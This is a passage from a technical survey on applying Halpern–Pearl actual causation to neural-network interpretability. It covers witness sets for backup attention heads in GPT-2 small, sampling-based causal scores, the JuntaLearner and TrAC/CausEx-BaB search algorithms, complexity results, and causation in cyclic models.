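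Other tests were less clear. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with either the selected heads or the known backups. The resulting margins differed by 0.99, which they call a close match, but removing eight random heads instead of the backups gave a margin within 1.24 of the backups' result. Growth agreed with each head's measured contribution to repair in 11 of 12 sets of removed heads and prompts, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. On eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit for repeating text always helped more than adding random heads, but it helped more than adding the model's next induction heads on five of the eight.

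The main limitation is that the researcher has to supply the primary heads. In GPT-2 small, earlier work had already identified them. In a new circuit, researchers would look for them with single-component tests, which could miss them if self-repair is strong.

### From some witness set to an average

Averaging over witness sets does not require a list of primary heads or backups. AC2 holds if *some* witness set exposes a change in the outcome. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, instead measure how often a randomly chosen witness set does so. They call the result probabilistic causal impact. To score a component X:

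1. Draw a set C of components to change, and keep it only if it contains X.
2. Draw a witness set T from the components outside C.
3. Draw alternative values c′ for C.
4. Run the model with C at its actual values and again with C at c′, holding T at its actual values both times.
5. Count the draw as a success if the outcome occurs in the first run but not in the second.

In a deterministic network with a fixed input, the first run just repeats the original one. The score is then

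impact of X = Σ p(C, T) × Pr(setting C to c′ changes the outcome while T is pinned),

where the sum covers every pair in which C contains X, and p(C, T) is the probability of drawing that pair.

In the three-component network with x = 1, suppose P is the only candidate, its alternative value is 0, and we pin B in half the draws. The answer is "no" when B is pinned and stays "yes" when B is free, so P's score is 0.5. The score would be 0.9 if we pinned B in nine draws out of ten, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that P is half a cause or that it supplied half the output.

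The score also depends on the alternative values. If we draw P uniformly from 0 to 1, only values below 0.5 change the answer, and only with B pinned, so the score falls to 0.25. If the threshold is 0.8, 80% of the values change the answer with B pinned and 40% do with B free, so the score is 0.6.

Urbaniak and colleagues illustrate the method with a bank that usually checks a man's credit and usually rejects a woman without a check. Alice has bad credit and does not get a loan. Her gender probably kept the bank from checking her credit, just as P keeps B at 0. Without witness sets, her credit scores 0.240 and her gender 0.210. If the tester sometimes holds "failed a credit check" at its actual value, gender scores 0.263 and credit 0.199, which is the right order, although credit still scores fairly high. About four fifths of credit's score comes from cases in which the bank would not have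 checked Alice as a woman, and from draws that change her gender along with her credit.

Urbaniak and colleagues also see an advantage in weighting witness sets. Suppose one person drops a lit match next to a fuel pump, and another drops one far away, where it sets fire to the tail of a squirrel that runs to the pump. A witness set exists in both cases, so its existence alone doesn't distinguish them. A distribution that gives little weight to freak circumstances gives the second person a lower score. This resembles Halpern's ranking of causes by their most normal witness, and it has the same difficulty in a neural network.

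### When a positive score means a cause

The exact size of the score depends on these choices, but whether it is positive depends on them much less. Urbaniak and colleagues prove two theorems about the score of a whole set C, summed over all witness sets:

- If C is an actual cause, its score is positive.
- If C has a positive score, it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The proof relies on the fact that no draw can have a negative score. A single witness with positive probability is enough to make the sum positive, and a positive sum must include at least one witness. The theorems require several conditions:

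- Every pair of non-overlapping sets C and T has some probability of being drawn.
- Every combination of alternative values has some probability too.
- No candidate is completely determined by the other candidates.
- If the values are continuous, small changes in C produce small changes in the output, and the witness moves the output past the threshold, not just onto it.

The last condition is necessary because any exact value of a continuous variable has probability zero. If a witness works only at P = 0.3 and not at nearby values, random sampling will never find it.

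The third condition is restrictive for neural networks. It fails if the candidates include a whole layer of neurons and a neuron in the next layer, because the layer completely determines that neuron. A researcher could either choose all the candidates from one layer or give up the guarantee. The condition doesn't apply to witnesses, so they could still come from other layers.

The paper's introduction describes a positive score as equivalent to being an actual cause. However, these two theorems do not cover AC3, the requirement that a cause have no unnecessary parts, which Urbaniak and colleagues treat separately. Without AC3, an irrelevant event can get a positive score, as in the earlier example of dropping a cigarette and sneezing. Suppose we are equally likely to change the cigarette alone, the sneeze alone, or both. The fire fails to start in the two cases without the cigarette, so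 the cigarette scores 2/3. One of those cases also changes the sneeze, so the sneeze scores 1/3.

We could avoid this by changing only one component at a time, but then we would miss joint causes. The lightning and the match would each score 0 if either alone was enough to burn down the forest. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend comparing the results for different set sizes when the scores have serious consequences.

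### Rare witnesses

A score can be positive but too small to detect. Suppose a primary component has eight backups, the outcome changes only if we pin all of them, and we pin each independently with probability 1/2. On average, only one draw in 256 pins all eight, so the score is at most about 0.004. A sample of a thousand draws would include no such draw about 2% of the time. With 20 backups, we would need about a million draws to expect one that pins them all.

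Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that finding rare witnesses by sampling can take as much computation as checking every combination, but argue that many models have regularities that greatly reduce the computation sampling needs. In their benchmark, adding components to a successful witness set never made it fail, so they could search small sets with little loss of accuracy. With a 60-minute limit, exact enumeration failed at 17 variables, while sampling remained usable up to somewhere between 73 and 145. Sampling gave correct attributions 85% of the time in models with up to 89 variables.

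Neural networks may not have this regularity. If P influences the output through a relay, pinning the relay blocks the effect we want to measure. A large witness set may include such a relay, while a small one may leave some backups free.

### Witnesses in activation patching

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the same idea to activation patching. They divide the components into three groups. The components in M take their values from the alternative prompt, those in the witness set W keep their original values, and the rest recompute. W can contain any component downstream of M, except those in M itself. The noising effect is then

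Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a)).

The witness-integrated set effect (WISE) is the average of this quantity over random choices of M and W. A denoising version restores M in a run on the alternative prompt and pins W at its alternative values.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated the noising effects of the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, with and without witness sets:

| Heads | Ordinary noising | Averaged over witness sets |
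|---|---|---|
| primary name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Ordinary noising ranks the backup heads far above the primary heads they replace. Averaging over witness sets raises the effect of the primary heads more than eightfold and ranks them above the backups. The backups still score 0.60, which fits the earlier finding that they contribute to the output even in the intact model.

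WISE averages the size of an effect, while probabilistic causal impact can count changes in a yes-or-no outcome. Sizes can cancel, but counts cannot. Suppose we again give P's direct route its own variable, D = P, so Y = D + B. With x = 1, we change P from 1 to 0:

| Pinned components | Y | Output lost | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | no |
| D | 2 | −1 | yes |
| B and D | 1 | 0 | yes |

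If all four witness sets are equally likely, the average loss is 0, even though P is an actual cause with the witness set {B}. Counting changed answers instead gives a score of 1/4. A WISE score near 0 can therefore mean that a component has no effect or that its effects under different witness sets cancel.

### How JuntaLearner searches for sets of heads

Estimating WISE directly requires many random sets for every candidate, which is too slow for a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore developed JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. In computer science, a junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs. The procedure gives every head an adjustable number, initially 0, and then repeats these steps:

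1. Add random noise to each head's number and select the k heads with the highest totals. These form M. Heads with higher numbers are more likely to be selected, but any head has a chance.
2. Choose none, half or all of the eligible downstream heads as witnesses.
3. Run the model on pairs of prompts, patching M and pinning the witnesses, and measure the loss of output.
4. Adjust the numbers to make sets with larger effects more likely.

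Selecting a head is a yes-or-no choice, so it has no gradient. JuntaLearner uses the actual choice when it runs the model, but treats it as smooth when calculating how to adjust the numbers that determine it.

The set size k decreases during training. On GPT-2 small, it goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. Large sets help to find heads that matter only in combination, because a random set of 20 of the 144 heads contains any given pair about 1.8% of the time, 190 times as often as a random set of two. Smaller sets then help to determine which heads were responsible. JuntaLearner moves to the next size once the leading heads have stopped changing and the gap between selected and unselected heads has stopped shrinking, or when it reaches the step limit for that size.

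The final numbers rank the heads poorly because the training method adjusts each head's step size to its recent gradients. A head with a large effect on a few steps can therefore end up with the same number as one with a small effect on every step. JuntaLearner instead adds up each head's gradients over the whole run, after rescaling each step and limiting how much any one step can add to the total.

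Patching several heads at once can reveal a backup without any pinning. In the three-component network, B is 0 on both inputs, so patching P and B together lowers Y from 1 to 0, just as patching P and pinning B does. However, patching them together credits both components, while pinning B credits only P.

### Removing one behaviour and sparing the others

Vaidyanathan and colleagues evaluate a ranking by taking its top heads as a circuit. Besides faithfulness, they measure two effects of noising the circuit. The first, kill, compares the loss of output with the loss from noising every candidate head:

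kill = (original output − output with the circuit noised) / (original output − output with all candidates noised).

The second measure, net, subtracts the average damage to other tasks from kill. It caps kill at 1 and counts any improvement on another task as zero damage. If noising a circuit removes 90% of its own task's output and an average of 15% of the others', its net score is 0.75. The researchers average each measure over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, to favour rankings that do well with only a few heads.

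The experiments tested three models on five tasks: completing names, matching verbs to subjects, adding two-digit numbers, repeating random words, and remembering which object is in which box. The table shows the average scores over the 15 model-task pairs.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
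| exact noising, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Matryoshka Attribution also learns a ranking, but it trains by patching everything outside the circuit. The patching methods in the table rank heads by signed effects, which worked better on average than ignoring the sign.

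With one setting per model, JuntaLearner does about as well as noising one head at a time. The tuned version does better, but it uses whichever settings scored highest for each task and measure, so some of its advantage may come from that selection.

We can learn little from these averages about the value of witness sets, because the setting chosen for all three models pins no witnesses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared settings and found that pinning every eligible head lowered all three measures on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it lowered kill and faithfulness but raised net. The estimated improvement in net was only 0.7 standard deviations, although the best setting for net pinned witnesses on all five Qwen tasks. The researchers suggest that Qwen may have many backup heads that serve several functions, but they did not test this.

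Pinning every downstream head could easily do harm, because it blocks every route from a patched head through later heads. For example, an early head that detects the repeated name can influence the name movers only through other components. Patching several heads at once may also have revealed most of the backups already. Starting with large sets improved all three measures on every model compared with using single heads throughout, though each estimated improvement was less than one standard deviation.

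On GPT-2 small, noising heads one at a time and edge attribution patching scored within a few hundredths of JuntaLearner on nearly every task. On Llama, JuntaLearner scored higher than all the attribution methods on the five tasks combined. It took at most 16 minutes on Llama, while exact noising took 97, because JuntaLearner's running time does not grow with the number of candidate heads. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact noising.

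The Qwen results show why removal alone is a poor test of a circuit. Integrated gradients matched the strongest methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but their net score was negative on three. They tended to pick the same heads for different tasks, so noising those heads damaged the model's other abilities.

None of these measures tests whether a ranking identifies actual causes. In the three-component network, kill is 0 for the circuit {P}, 0 for {B} and 1 for {P, B}. A ranking that puts the idle backup, B, first therefore scores as well as one that puts P first. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove the behaviour, since we have to disable the backup too. But it means pinning could help us identify causes better without improving kill.

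### A score in place of a verdict

JuntaLearner's circuits may not be minimal. The researcher chooses how many heads to keep, and a head may rank highly because it often appeared in successful sets with other heads. The random-sampling estimate of WISE reduces this problem by comparing sets of the same size with and without each head. Even so, a head that does nothing may not score 0. For example, if we test only the cigarette and the sneeze, one at a time, the cigarette scores 1 and the sneeze scores −1, because sets without the sneeze do better than those with it.

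The averages also don't provide a yes-or-no verdict. A loss of 1.16 in the logit difference may change the answer on a prompt where the model slightly preferred the right name, but not where the preference was strong. JuntaLearner trains on 100 to 200 pairs of prompts, so its ranking describes the task as a whole rather than any particular answer.

A researcher could still use the ranking to look for causes of one answer by noising a few of the top-ranked heads on that prompt, pinning various sets of later heads, and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the noised heads satisfy AC2, and the pinned heads are the witness set. To establish AC3, she would also have to show that no smaller set of the noised heads works with any witness set or any permitted alternative values, which random draws cannot prove, however many of them fail.

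## Algorithms that search for causes, and what they cost

We can rule out every smaller cause by testing all the cases one by one, or by finding arguments that cover many cases at once. Two algorithms from 2026 use such arguments to find every actual cause, but only in models with up to about 30 variables.

### Three roles for every component

In a test of AC2, each component belongs to the candidate cause, or the tester pins it at its actual value, or it recomputes freely. If every component has just two possible values, a component in the candidate cause can only switch to the other one, so a model with n components has about 3ⁿ cases.

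For 15 components, that is about 14 million cases. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, it is about 5 × 10⁶⁸, even with only one replacement value per head. Allowing three possible values per component raises the count for 15 components to more than a billion.

A researcher could limit how many heads to change or pin at once. The conditional co-ablation experiment on GPT-2 small made about 2,300 runs per second. At that speed, a search on a single prompt would take:

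| Heads changed or pinned | Cases | Time |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 31,032 | 13 seconds |
| up to 3 | 3.4 million | 25 minutes |
| up to 4 | 261 million | 32 hours |
| exactly 11 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 260 million years |

Some of these cases are redundant, because pinning a head has no effect unless an earlier head has changed. But small sets may not be enough. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and froze their eight backups, so they changed or pinned 11 heads in total.

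### Checking one candidate

Checking a single candidate can also be hard. A problem is in the complexity class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check, though it may take a long time to find. AC2 is in NP because one run of the model can check a witness. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. AC3 is in co-NP because a smaller set with its own witness proves that the candidate is not minimal.

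Halpern showed that checking a candidate cause under the modified definition combines an NP problem with a co-NP problem, which places it in a class called D₁ᴾ or DP. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) notes that this class is at least as hard as both NP and co-NP, and most likely harder.

Under the original definition, even checking a proposed witness can require a search. The outcome must still occur whichever of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of those variables. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) determines the complexity class for the updated definition and summarises earlier results for the original one. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class.

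| Version | Difficulty of checking one candidate |
|---|---|
| Original, two values per variable | NP-complete |
| Original, any number of values | Σ₂ᴾ-complete (a search within a search) |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete (two such nested searches) |
| Modified | D₁ᴾ-complete (two ordinary searches) |

The modified definition is therefore easier to check in general, but not when every variable can take only two values. A cause under the original definition always has one member, so checking it requires no separate search for smaller causes.

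A simple example shows why choosing a witness set is hard even for one component. Suppose A = 1, and n neurons X₁, …, Xₙ each copy A. A final component outputs Y = 0 if A = 0 and a given logical formula is true of the X values, and Y = 1 otherwise. When we set A to 0, every X becomes 0 unless we hold it at 1. Choosing a witness set is therefore the same as choosing a truth value for every variable in the formula, and A = 1 is a cause of Y = 1 exactly when some choice makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

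For instance, the formula might require exactly one of X₁ and X₂ to be 1. We then have to pin one of them but not the other, so a larger witness set can fail where a smaller one works. ReLU neurons can compute any such formula, because NOT a is 1 − a and a AND b is ReLU(a + b − 1). (The construction treats the neurons that evaluate the formula as a single component, so the tester can't pin them separately.)

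These worst-case results show that no method is likely to be fast on every network, but a trained network might be much easier than the hardest one of its size.

### TrAC: working backwards from the opposite outcome

Tracing Actual Causes (TrAC), the algorithm of Woydt and colleagues, starts from the outcome that did not happen and works back towards its possible causes:

1. Go backwards through the equations and record every combination of values that is compatible with the opposite outcome.
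2. List the sets of components to test. Start with the output and repeatedly replace components with their direct inputs, keep them, or drop them.
3. For each set, ignore the equations of its members, since the tester will set their values, and update the list of compatible combinations.
4. Divide the set into a candidate cause and a witness set in every possible way. The candidate satisfies AC2 if some compatible combination has the actual context and the actual values of the witness set.
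5. Discard every candidate that contains a smaller one.

We can try this on the primary component P and its backup B, with x = 1 and each component limited to 0 or 1. The answer is "no" only if P and B are both 0.

| Candidate | Pinned | Compatible combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | nothing | none, because P = 0 activates B | fails AC2 |
| B | nothing | none, because P stays at 1 | fails AC2 |
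| P | B at 0 | P = 0, B = 0 | satisfies AC2 |
| B | P at 1 | none | fails AC2 |
| P and B | nothing | P = 0, B = 0 | satisfies AC2, but contains P |

TrAC therefore returns P = 1 as the only cause, as we found earlier by hand.

Woydt and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns all the actual causes and nothing else. It can't miss a cause because every member of a cause, and of its smallest witness set, must have a route to the output that avoids the other members. Otherwise the member's value would make no difference and we could drop it. Working backwards from the output along these routes therefore eventually produces every cause and its smallest witness set.

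The algorithm doesn't have to try alternative values one at a time, because the list of compatible combinations already includes them. It may still need up to 3ᵃ lookups, where a is the number of components that can influence the output, but in practice it skips most of them. If no compatible combination for a set has the actual context, as in the first two rows of the table, no division of that set can work, so the algorithm skips it. It also removes sets that contain known causes. Together, these two steps eliminated over 97% of the sets on average in denser models with at least ten components, and 73% to 94% in sparse ones.

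Woydt and colleagues tested TrAC on 390 random models with 3 to 15 Boolean components. Each equation was an AND or OR gate with some inputs negated, so none of the models was a neural network. With 15 components, the average running time ranged from 0.3 seconds for the sparsest models to about 13 minutes for the densest. With 16 components, the program ran out of memory on a computer with 32 gigabytes.

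Memory is the limit because the list of combinations can double with each additional Boolean variable. Doubling the memory would allow only about one more component. With two values each, 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

With continuous values, the algorithm would have to store ranges instead of individual combinations. Going backwards through our original network, for example, x = 1, B = 0 is compatible with every value of P from 2/3 upwards. Woydt and colleagues describe ways to handle ranges for some kinds of equation, but tested only Boolean models. They also describe a version that needs less computation because it records the possible values of each variable separately. This version can rule out candidates but not confirm them, because values that are possible separately may be impossible together. For example, if an output is 1 only when its two inputs differ, then an output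 of 1 allows either input to be 0, but not both.

### CausEx-BaB: one calculation for many witness sets

CausEx-BaB, Strobel and colleagues' algorithm, computes a lower and an upper bound on a neural network's output for a whole group of witness sets. If the bounds show that the outcome stays the same for every set in the group, the algorithm discards the group. If they show that the outcome changes for every set, the candidate satisfies AC2. Otherwise, the algorithm picks a variable it has not yet pinned or left free, splits the group into sets that pin it and sets that leave it free, and computes bounds for each half.

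The variables in this method are features of the *input*, and the neural network is a single equation that turns them into an output. A separate structural model describes how the features influence each other.

In the loan example, the bank's network gives an applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more counts as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The example assumes that income influences expenses, that income and expenses influence cashflow, and that cashflow and the guarantor influence unsecured exposure. Because of this applicant's background factors, removing the negative cashflow would create unsecured exposure.

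The algorithm first tests each feature alone:

| Feature changed | First bounds or score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| high income | 0.08 to 1.00 | after two rounds of splitting, high risk in every case |
| high expenses | exactly 0.41 | cause, with nothing pinned |
| negative cashflow | inconclusive | cause, if unsecured exposure stays absent |
| unsecured exposure | a single score of at least 0.5 | not a cause |
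| guarantor | 0.35 to 0.83 | after one split, high risk in every case |

Negative cashflow and unsecured exposure play the same roles as P and B, so the tester has to hold unsecured exposure fixed to show that negative cashflow is a cause. No larger set is a minimal cause. The table required 15 bound calculations, whereas brute force could need 80 runs, one for each of the 16 witness sets of each feature.

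Strobel and colleagues prove that their algorithm also finds every actual cause, each with a smallest possible witness set. At worst, though, it examines about twice as many cases as brute force, and computing each bound takes longer than an ordinary run. It is faster only if the bounds settle most groups early, and that depends heavily on which variable it splits on. Splitting on the variable with the widest range of possible values worked far better than six other rules.

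They compared it with brute force and two earlier methods. Ibrahim and Pretschner's 2020 method translates the definition into constraints for a general-purpose solver. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles's 2025 method is a heuristic search that samples alternative values. It works with non-Boolean models and models whose equations are hidden, but it may miss causes or return sets that aren't minimal. The benchmark used random structural models and trained networks with 480 hidden neurons. They did nine runs for each number of features, with a limit of 180 seconds per run.

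| Method | Exact? | All runs finished up to | All runs timed out from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausEx-BaB | yes | 28 features | 34 features |
| brute force | yes | 20 features | 22 features |
| Reyd and colleagues' method | no | 12 features | 16 features |
| Ibrahim and Pretschner's method | yes | none | 10 features |

At 30 features, a third of the CausEx-BaB runs timed out. The two earlier methods did better in Woydt and colleagues' tests, where they were faster than TrAC. But those tests involved no neural network and required finding only one cause, which is easier than finding all of them. Drawing witness sets at random, as Urbaniak and colleagues do, also avoids the full search but may miss rare witnesses.

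The running time depended much more on the number of features than on the size of the network. With ten features, CausEx-BaB took about four seconds whether the network had 96 or 8,160 hidden neurons. This is encouraging for studying a few parts of a large network, but it doesn't help if every neuron is a variable.

The causes were also large. Of 10,885 minimal causes, more than 80% had at least six members and only 1.7% had one or two, so a researcher who tested features only singly or in pairs would have missed nearly all of them. A few models with very many causes may account for much of this total, and trained language models may behave differently from random structural models.

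### When inputs depend on each other

Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that predicts which households in the main US food-assistance programme received an incorrect benefit decision. Ten of its 20 yes-or-no inputs followed from the other ten. For example, a household passes the asset test only if its assets are below a limit, which is higher for households with an elderly or disabled member. They built the structural model from the programme's regulations and looked for what caused the network to flag a household.

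They ran the algorithm on all 11 distinct household profiles that the network had flagged, once with these dependencies and once with the 20 inputs treated as independent. Ignoring the dependencies raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50. Of the 1,118 causes found this way, 14.9% were spurious under the assumed model, meaning that changing the supposed cause no longer changed the decision when the dependent inputs were recomputed.

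However, "spurious" is too strong under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. Treating the inputs as independent is equivalent to pinning all the inputs outside the candidate cause, which AC2 allows. Each of these sets therefore satisfies AC2 even in the model with dependencies, and must be a cause or contain one. The 14.9% measures how often changing the inputs in a set affects the output only because other inputs are pinned, just as A = 1 counted as a cause in the earlier network only with S pinned. This matters to a caseworker, who can't change a household's assets while keeping the result of the asset test fixed.

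The percentage also depends on the structural model and the network. It was 5.0% in the random benchmark. Ignoring dependencies affected minimality more there, since 74.3% of the reported causes changed the outcome but contained more features than necessary.

### Pixels as causes

Image classifiers are another case where the variables are inputs. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) discusses a model with only two levels below the context, the pixels and the output. The model has no variables for the hidden layers, so it can't identify causes inside the network.

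No pixel influences another in this model, so holding pixels fixed has no effect. The search therefore only has to cover sets of pixels, which gives 2ⁿ cases for n pixels instead of 3ⁿ. Even so, an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such sets.

Chockler and Halpern define an explanation as a minimal set of values that guarantees the output in every context under consideration and includes part of a cause. They prove that the second requirement is met automatically if the variables are independent and some change to them would alter the output. If the variables depend on each other, it can fail, as with the henchman, whose shot guarantees the victim's death but is not part of any cause. Components inside a network usually depend on each other, so a circuit can guarantee the output without containing any part of a cause.

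Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, avoid the full search by working from coarse regions to fine ones. Their method divides the image into four parts, masks them in every combination, and calculates each part's degree of responsibility. It then divides the responsible parts further. It repeats this process with different divisions and averages the scores. Finally, it adds pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier gives its original label again.

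This works if the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible regions. The researchers found this to be true in their experiments, but they can't guarantee it. The same approach inside a transformer might start with layers and then divide them into heads. But a layer's score could be misleading, because heads in one layer may do unrelated or even opposing jobs, whereas neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object.

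### Exact searches inside a network

TrAC and CausEx-BaB could in principle treat internal components as variables, since a neural network is a structural model. Strobel and colleagues point out that with continuous values, the search would no longer cover a finite list of cases. A researcher would first have to specify which interventions are allowed and define minimality.

The bounds can still prove that a set of components is directly sufficient for the outcome. In our network, if we hold P at 1 and let B take any value from 0 to 1, Y must be between 1 and 2. A single calculation therefore proves that P = 1 guarantees a "yes" for every such value of B.

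Simple bounds become loose when components depend on each other. In the network with S = A and Y = 1 + A − S, Y is always 1. But if we know only that A and S are each between 0 and 1, we can conclude only that Y is between 0 and 2. Splitting the ranges eventually fixes this, but takes more calculations. A deep transformer has many such dependencies, so its bounds may be too loose to be useful unless the ranges are split many times.

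How hard it is to verify a circuit depends on how much we claim about it. Suppose we want to check the 26-head circuit for completing names on one prompt, with fixed replacement values for the ablated heads. Using the grades of minimality from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a brute-force check would take:

| Claim about the circuit | Runs | Time at 2,300 runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| faithful | 1 | under a second |
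| locally minimal: no single head is removable | 26 | under a second |
| subset-minimal: no smaller selection of its heads is faithful | 67 million | 8 hours |
| cardinally minimal: no circuit in the model has fewer heads | 8 × 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ years |

The third check takes only 26 runs if adding heads to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, but the opposing heads in GPT-2 small can violate this condition.

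Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in a language model, so an exhaustive search of this size is already practical. Letting the tester pin neurons as well would raise the number of cases to 531,441 per question, which is still manageable.

For larger sets of components, the number of causes can be as much of an obstacle as the difficulty of finding each one. A threshold unit with 144 equal inputs and a threshold of 73 has about 1.5 × 10⁴² minimal causes, too many for any algorithm to list.

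A more realistic approach is to search a short list of heads exhaustively. The three name movers and their eight known backups have 3¹¹ = 177,147 cases, which would take about 77 seconds per prompt if each head has one replacement value. Any set that changes the answer in this search also satisfies AC2 in the full model, because the other heads are left to recompute. But if the search finds no cause, or no smaller one, that result holds only for the list, since the missing witness might include a head outside it.

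## Networks with feedback and repeated steps

The exact searches work only if every intervention has exactly one result, which is guaranteed in acyclic networks but not in networks with feedback. Woydt and colleagues assume an acyclic model throughout, and their proof depends on the single set of values that each intervention produces. AC2 also requires a single result, because "the outcome changes" has no clear meaning if one intervention can end in several outcomes.

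### Several solutions or none

Suppose two units inhibit each other:

- X = ReLU(1 − 2Y)
- Y = ReLU(1 − 2X)

Three pairs of values (X, Y) satisfy both equations: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3). If the answer is "yes" when X is at least 0.5, it is "yes" in the first state and "no" in the other two. The context does not determine which state the network is in.

Other loops have no solution. If X = 1 + ReLU(X), then X must be at least 1, so ReLU(X) = X and the equation becomes X = 1 + X, which is impossible.

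*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) points out that a model with a unique solution can also lose it after an intervention. Suppose a third unit, Z, can be 0 or 1 and also inhibits Y, so that Y = ReLU(1 − 2X − Z). If Z is 1, Y must be 0 and X must be 1. Setting Z to 0 restores the original pair with its three solutions, so the model doesn't determine what X would have been if Z had been 0.

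An intervention can also remove the only solution. If X = 1 + ReLU(X − 3G) and G = 1, the only solution is X = 1. Setting G to 0 gives the equation above, X = 1 + ReLU(X), which has no solution.

### Some solutions or all of them

Halpern and Pearl suggest a definition for models like these in an appendix. Since the context no longer determines every value, we first have to specify the actual state, for example (1, 0). They then adapt the older version of their definition, in which the tester may set the witness set to values it did not actually have. It now has two requirements:

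- With the candidate at an alternative value, the outcome fails in *at least one* solution.
- With the candidate at its actual value and the witness set unchanged, the outcome holds in *every* solution, even if some of the remaining variables return to their actual values.

The modified version could drop the second requirement because, in an acyclic model, setting components to the values they already have changes nothing. This does not hold in a network with a loop. Suppose the network in state (1, 0) also contains a unit U with no connections to the others. If we set U to 0, the equations for X and Y still have three solutions, two of which give the answer "no". Without the second requirement, U would therefore count as a cause of a "yes" that it could not influence. The second requirement excludes U because the same two solutions exist when U keeps its actual value.

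Requiring the outcome to fail in *every* solution creates a different problem. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, notes that a statement about all solutions is trivially true when there are none. G = 1 would then be a cause of any outcome, including one in an unconnected part of the network. A definition could separately require that a solution exists, which *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2014) expresses by saying that "true" holds in some solution.

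The table shows how these tests treat our examples when the outcome is that X is at least 0.5.

| Value and change | Solutions after the change | Fails in some solution | Fails in all solutions | Halpern and Pearl's appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 0, set to 1 | one | yes | yes | cause |
| Z = 1, set to 0 | three | yes | no | cause |
| U = 1, set to 0 | three | yes | no | no |
| G = 1, set to 0 | none | no | yes, trivially | no |

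Z is the hardest case because it guaranteed the "yes", but the network might have reached the same state without it. Calling Z a cause therefore means only that the "yes" was no longer guaranteed without Z.

For the original two units in state (1, 0), the appendix definition makes X = 1 and Y = 0 causes of each other. Each intervention breaks the loop and has one result, so both verdicts are clear. But they don't explain why the network is in this state instead of (0, 1), since the same reasoning would apply there with the roles reversed. Halpern and Pearl say they had not tested the definition on examples, partly because the standard examples are acyclic.

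### Loops with exactly one solution

Some models with loops still have exactly one solution after every intervention. *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* gives an example in which setting X to x makes Y = −x, and setting Y to y makes X = y. Without an intervention, the only solution is X = Y = 0. Halpern treats all models with this property, with or without loops, as a separate class, slightly larger than the class of acyclic models. We can apply AC2 to these models without changing it.

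Bongers and colleagues study when solutions exist and are unique, but do not define actual causes. Their central condition, unique solvability, roughly means that the equations for a group of variables have one solution in terms of the other variables that appear in them, as *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020) explains. Each of our two units meets this condition separately, since Y determines X and X determines Y, but the two together do not.

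Whether the pair X = ReLU(1 − sY) and Y = ReLU(1 − sX) meets the condition depends on s, the strength of the inhibition.

| Strength s | Solutions |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | one: (2/3, 2/3) |
| 1 | infinitely many: any two values from 0 to 1 that add up to 1 |
| 2 | three: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3) |

If s is less than 1, there is exactly one solution. Going once around the loop multiplies the difference between two possible values of X by at most s². If both values were solutions, the loop would leave their difference unchanged, so the difference must be 0.

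Bongers and colleagues also show that, under a similar condition, we can replace a group of variables with a "black box" that has one output for each input, without changing the effects of any intervention on the remaining variables. We could therefore treat a weakly inhibiting pair as a single component, but we could then no longer ask which of its units was a cause. We can't treat the pair with s = 2 this way, because it has three possible outputs for the same input.

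### Causes without structural equations

Halpern and Pass compare whole states of the world instead of solving equations. Their definition orders states by how close they are to the actual one, as in Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. A is a cause of E if both are true and there is some true statement C such that E is false in the closest states where A is false and C is still true. A must also be minimal. C plays the same role as the witness set, so choosing "B = 0" as C corresponds to holding the backup at 0.

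The ordering can exclude far-fetched alternatives. In one of their examples, Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a secret 100-digit code. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts running away as a cause of the explosion, because one of his alternatives was to enter the right code. If C may only list actual values, whether running away is a cause under the new definition depends on what Bob would have done had he stayed, so it is not a cause if he doesn't know the code. They point out that this seems wrong for a one-digit code, which he could have guessed.

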